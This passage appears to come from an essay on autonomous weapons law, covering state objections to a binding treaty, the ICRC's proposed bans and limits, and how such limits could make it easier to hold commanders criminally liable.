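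The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons, that the weapons may reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The United States also relies on existing law. It accepts that machines cannot take over human responsibility for compliance, but it has opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

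These objections are reasonable for distinction and proportionality, which already bind anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. They are weaker for punishment, because existing criminal law has no clear offence for a commander who recklessly releases such a weapon. But a binding treaty would not necessarily create that offence, since the proposals in Geneva were mainly about limits on the weapons.

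The ICRC's position paper treats accountability as a separate subject and argues for limits on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants states to ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all others, it wants limits on targets, area, duration, scale and use near civilians, and a requirement that people can intervene. It argues that a commander can judge every possible strike in advance only if there are few possibilities. It also cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had used them widely.

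Such limits could also make punishment more certain. States could make exceeding a limit an offence in itself, with a modest sentence and a good chance of conviction. If the rules allowed a weapon to search for two hours and a commander left it active for twelve, prosecutors would not have to prove what he believed about the people it killed. States could create this offence in their own military law without waiting for 2028.
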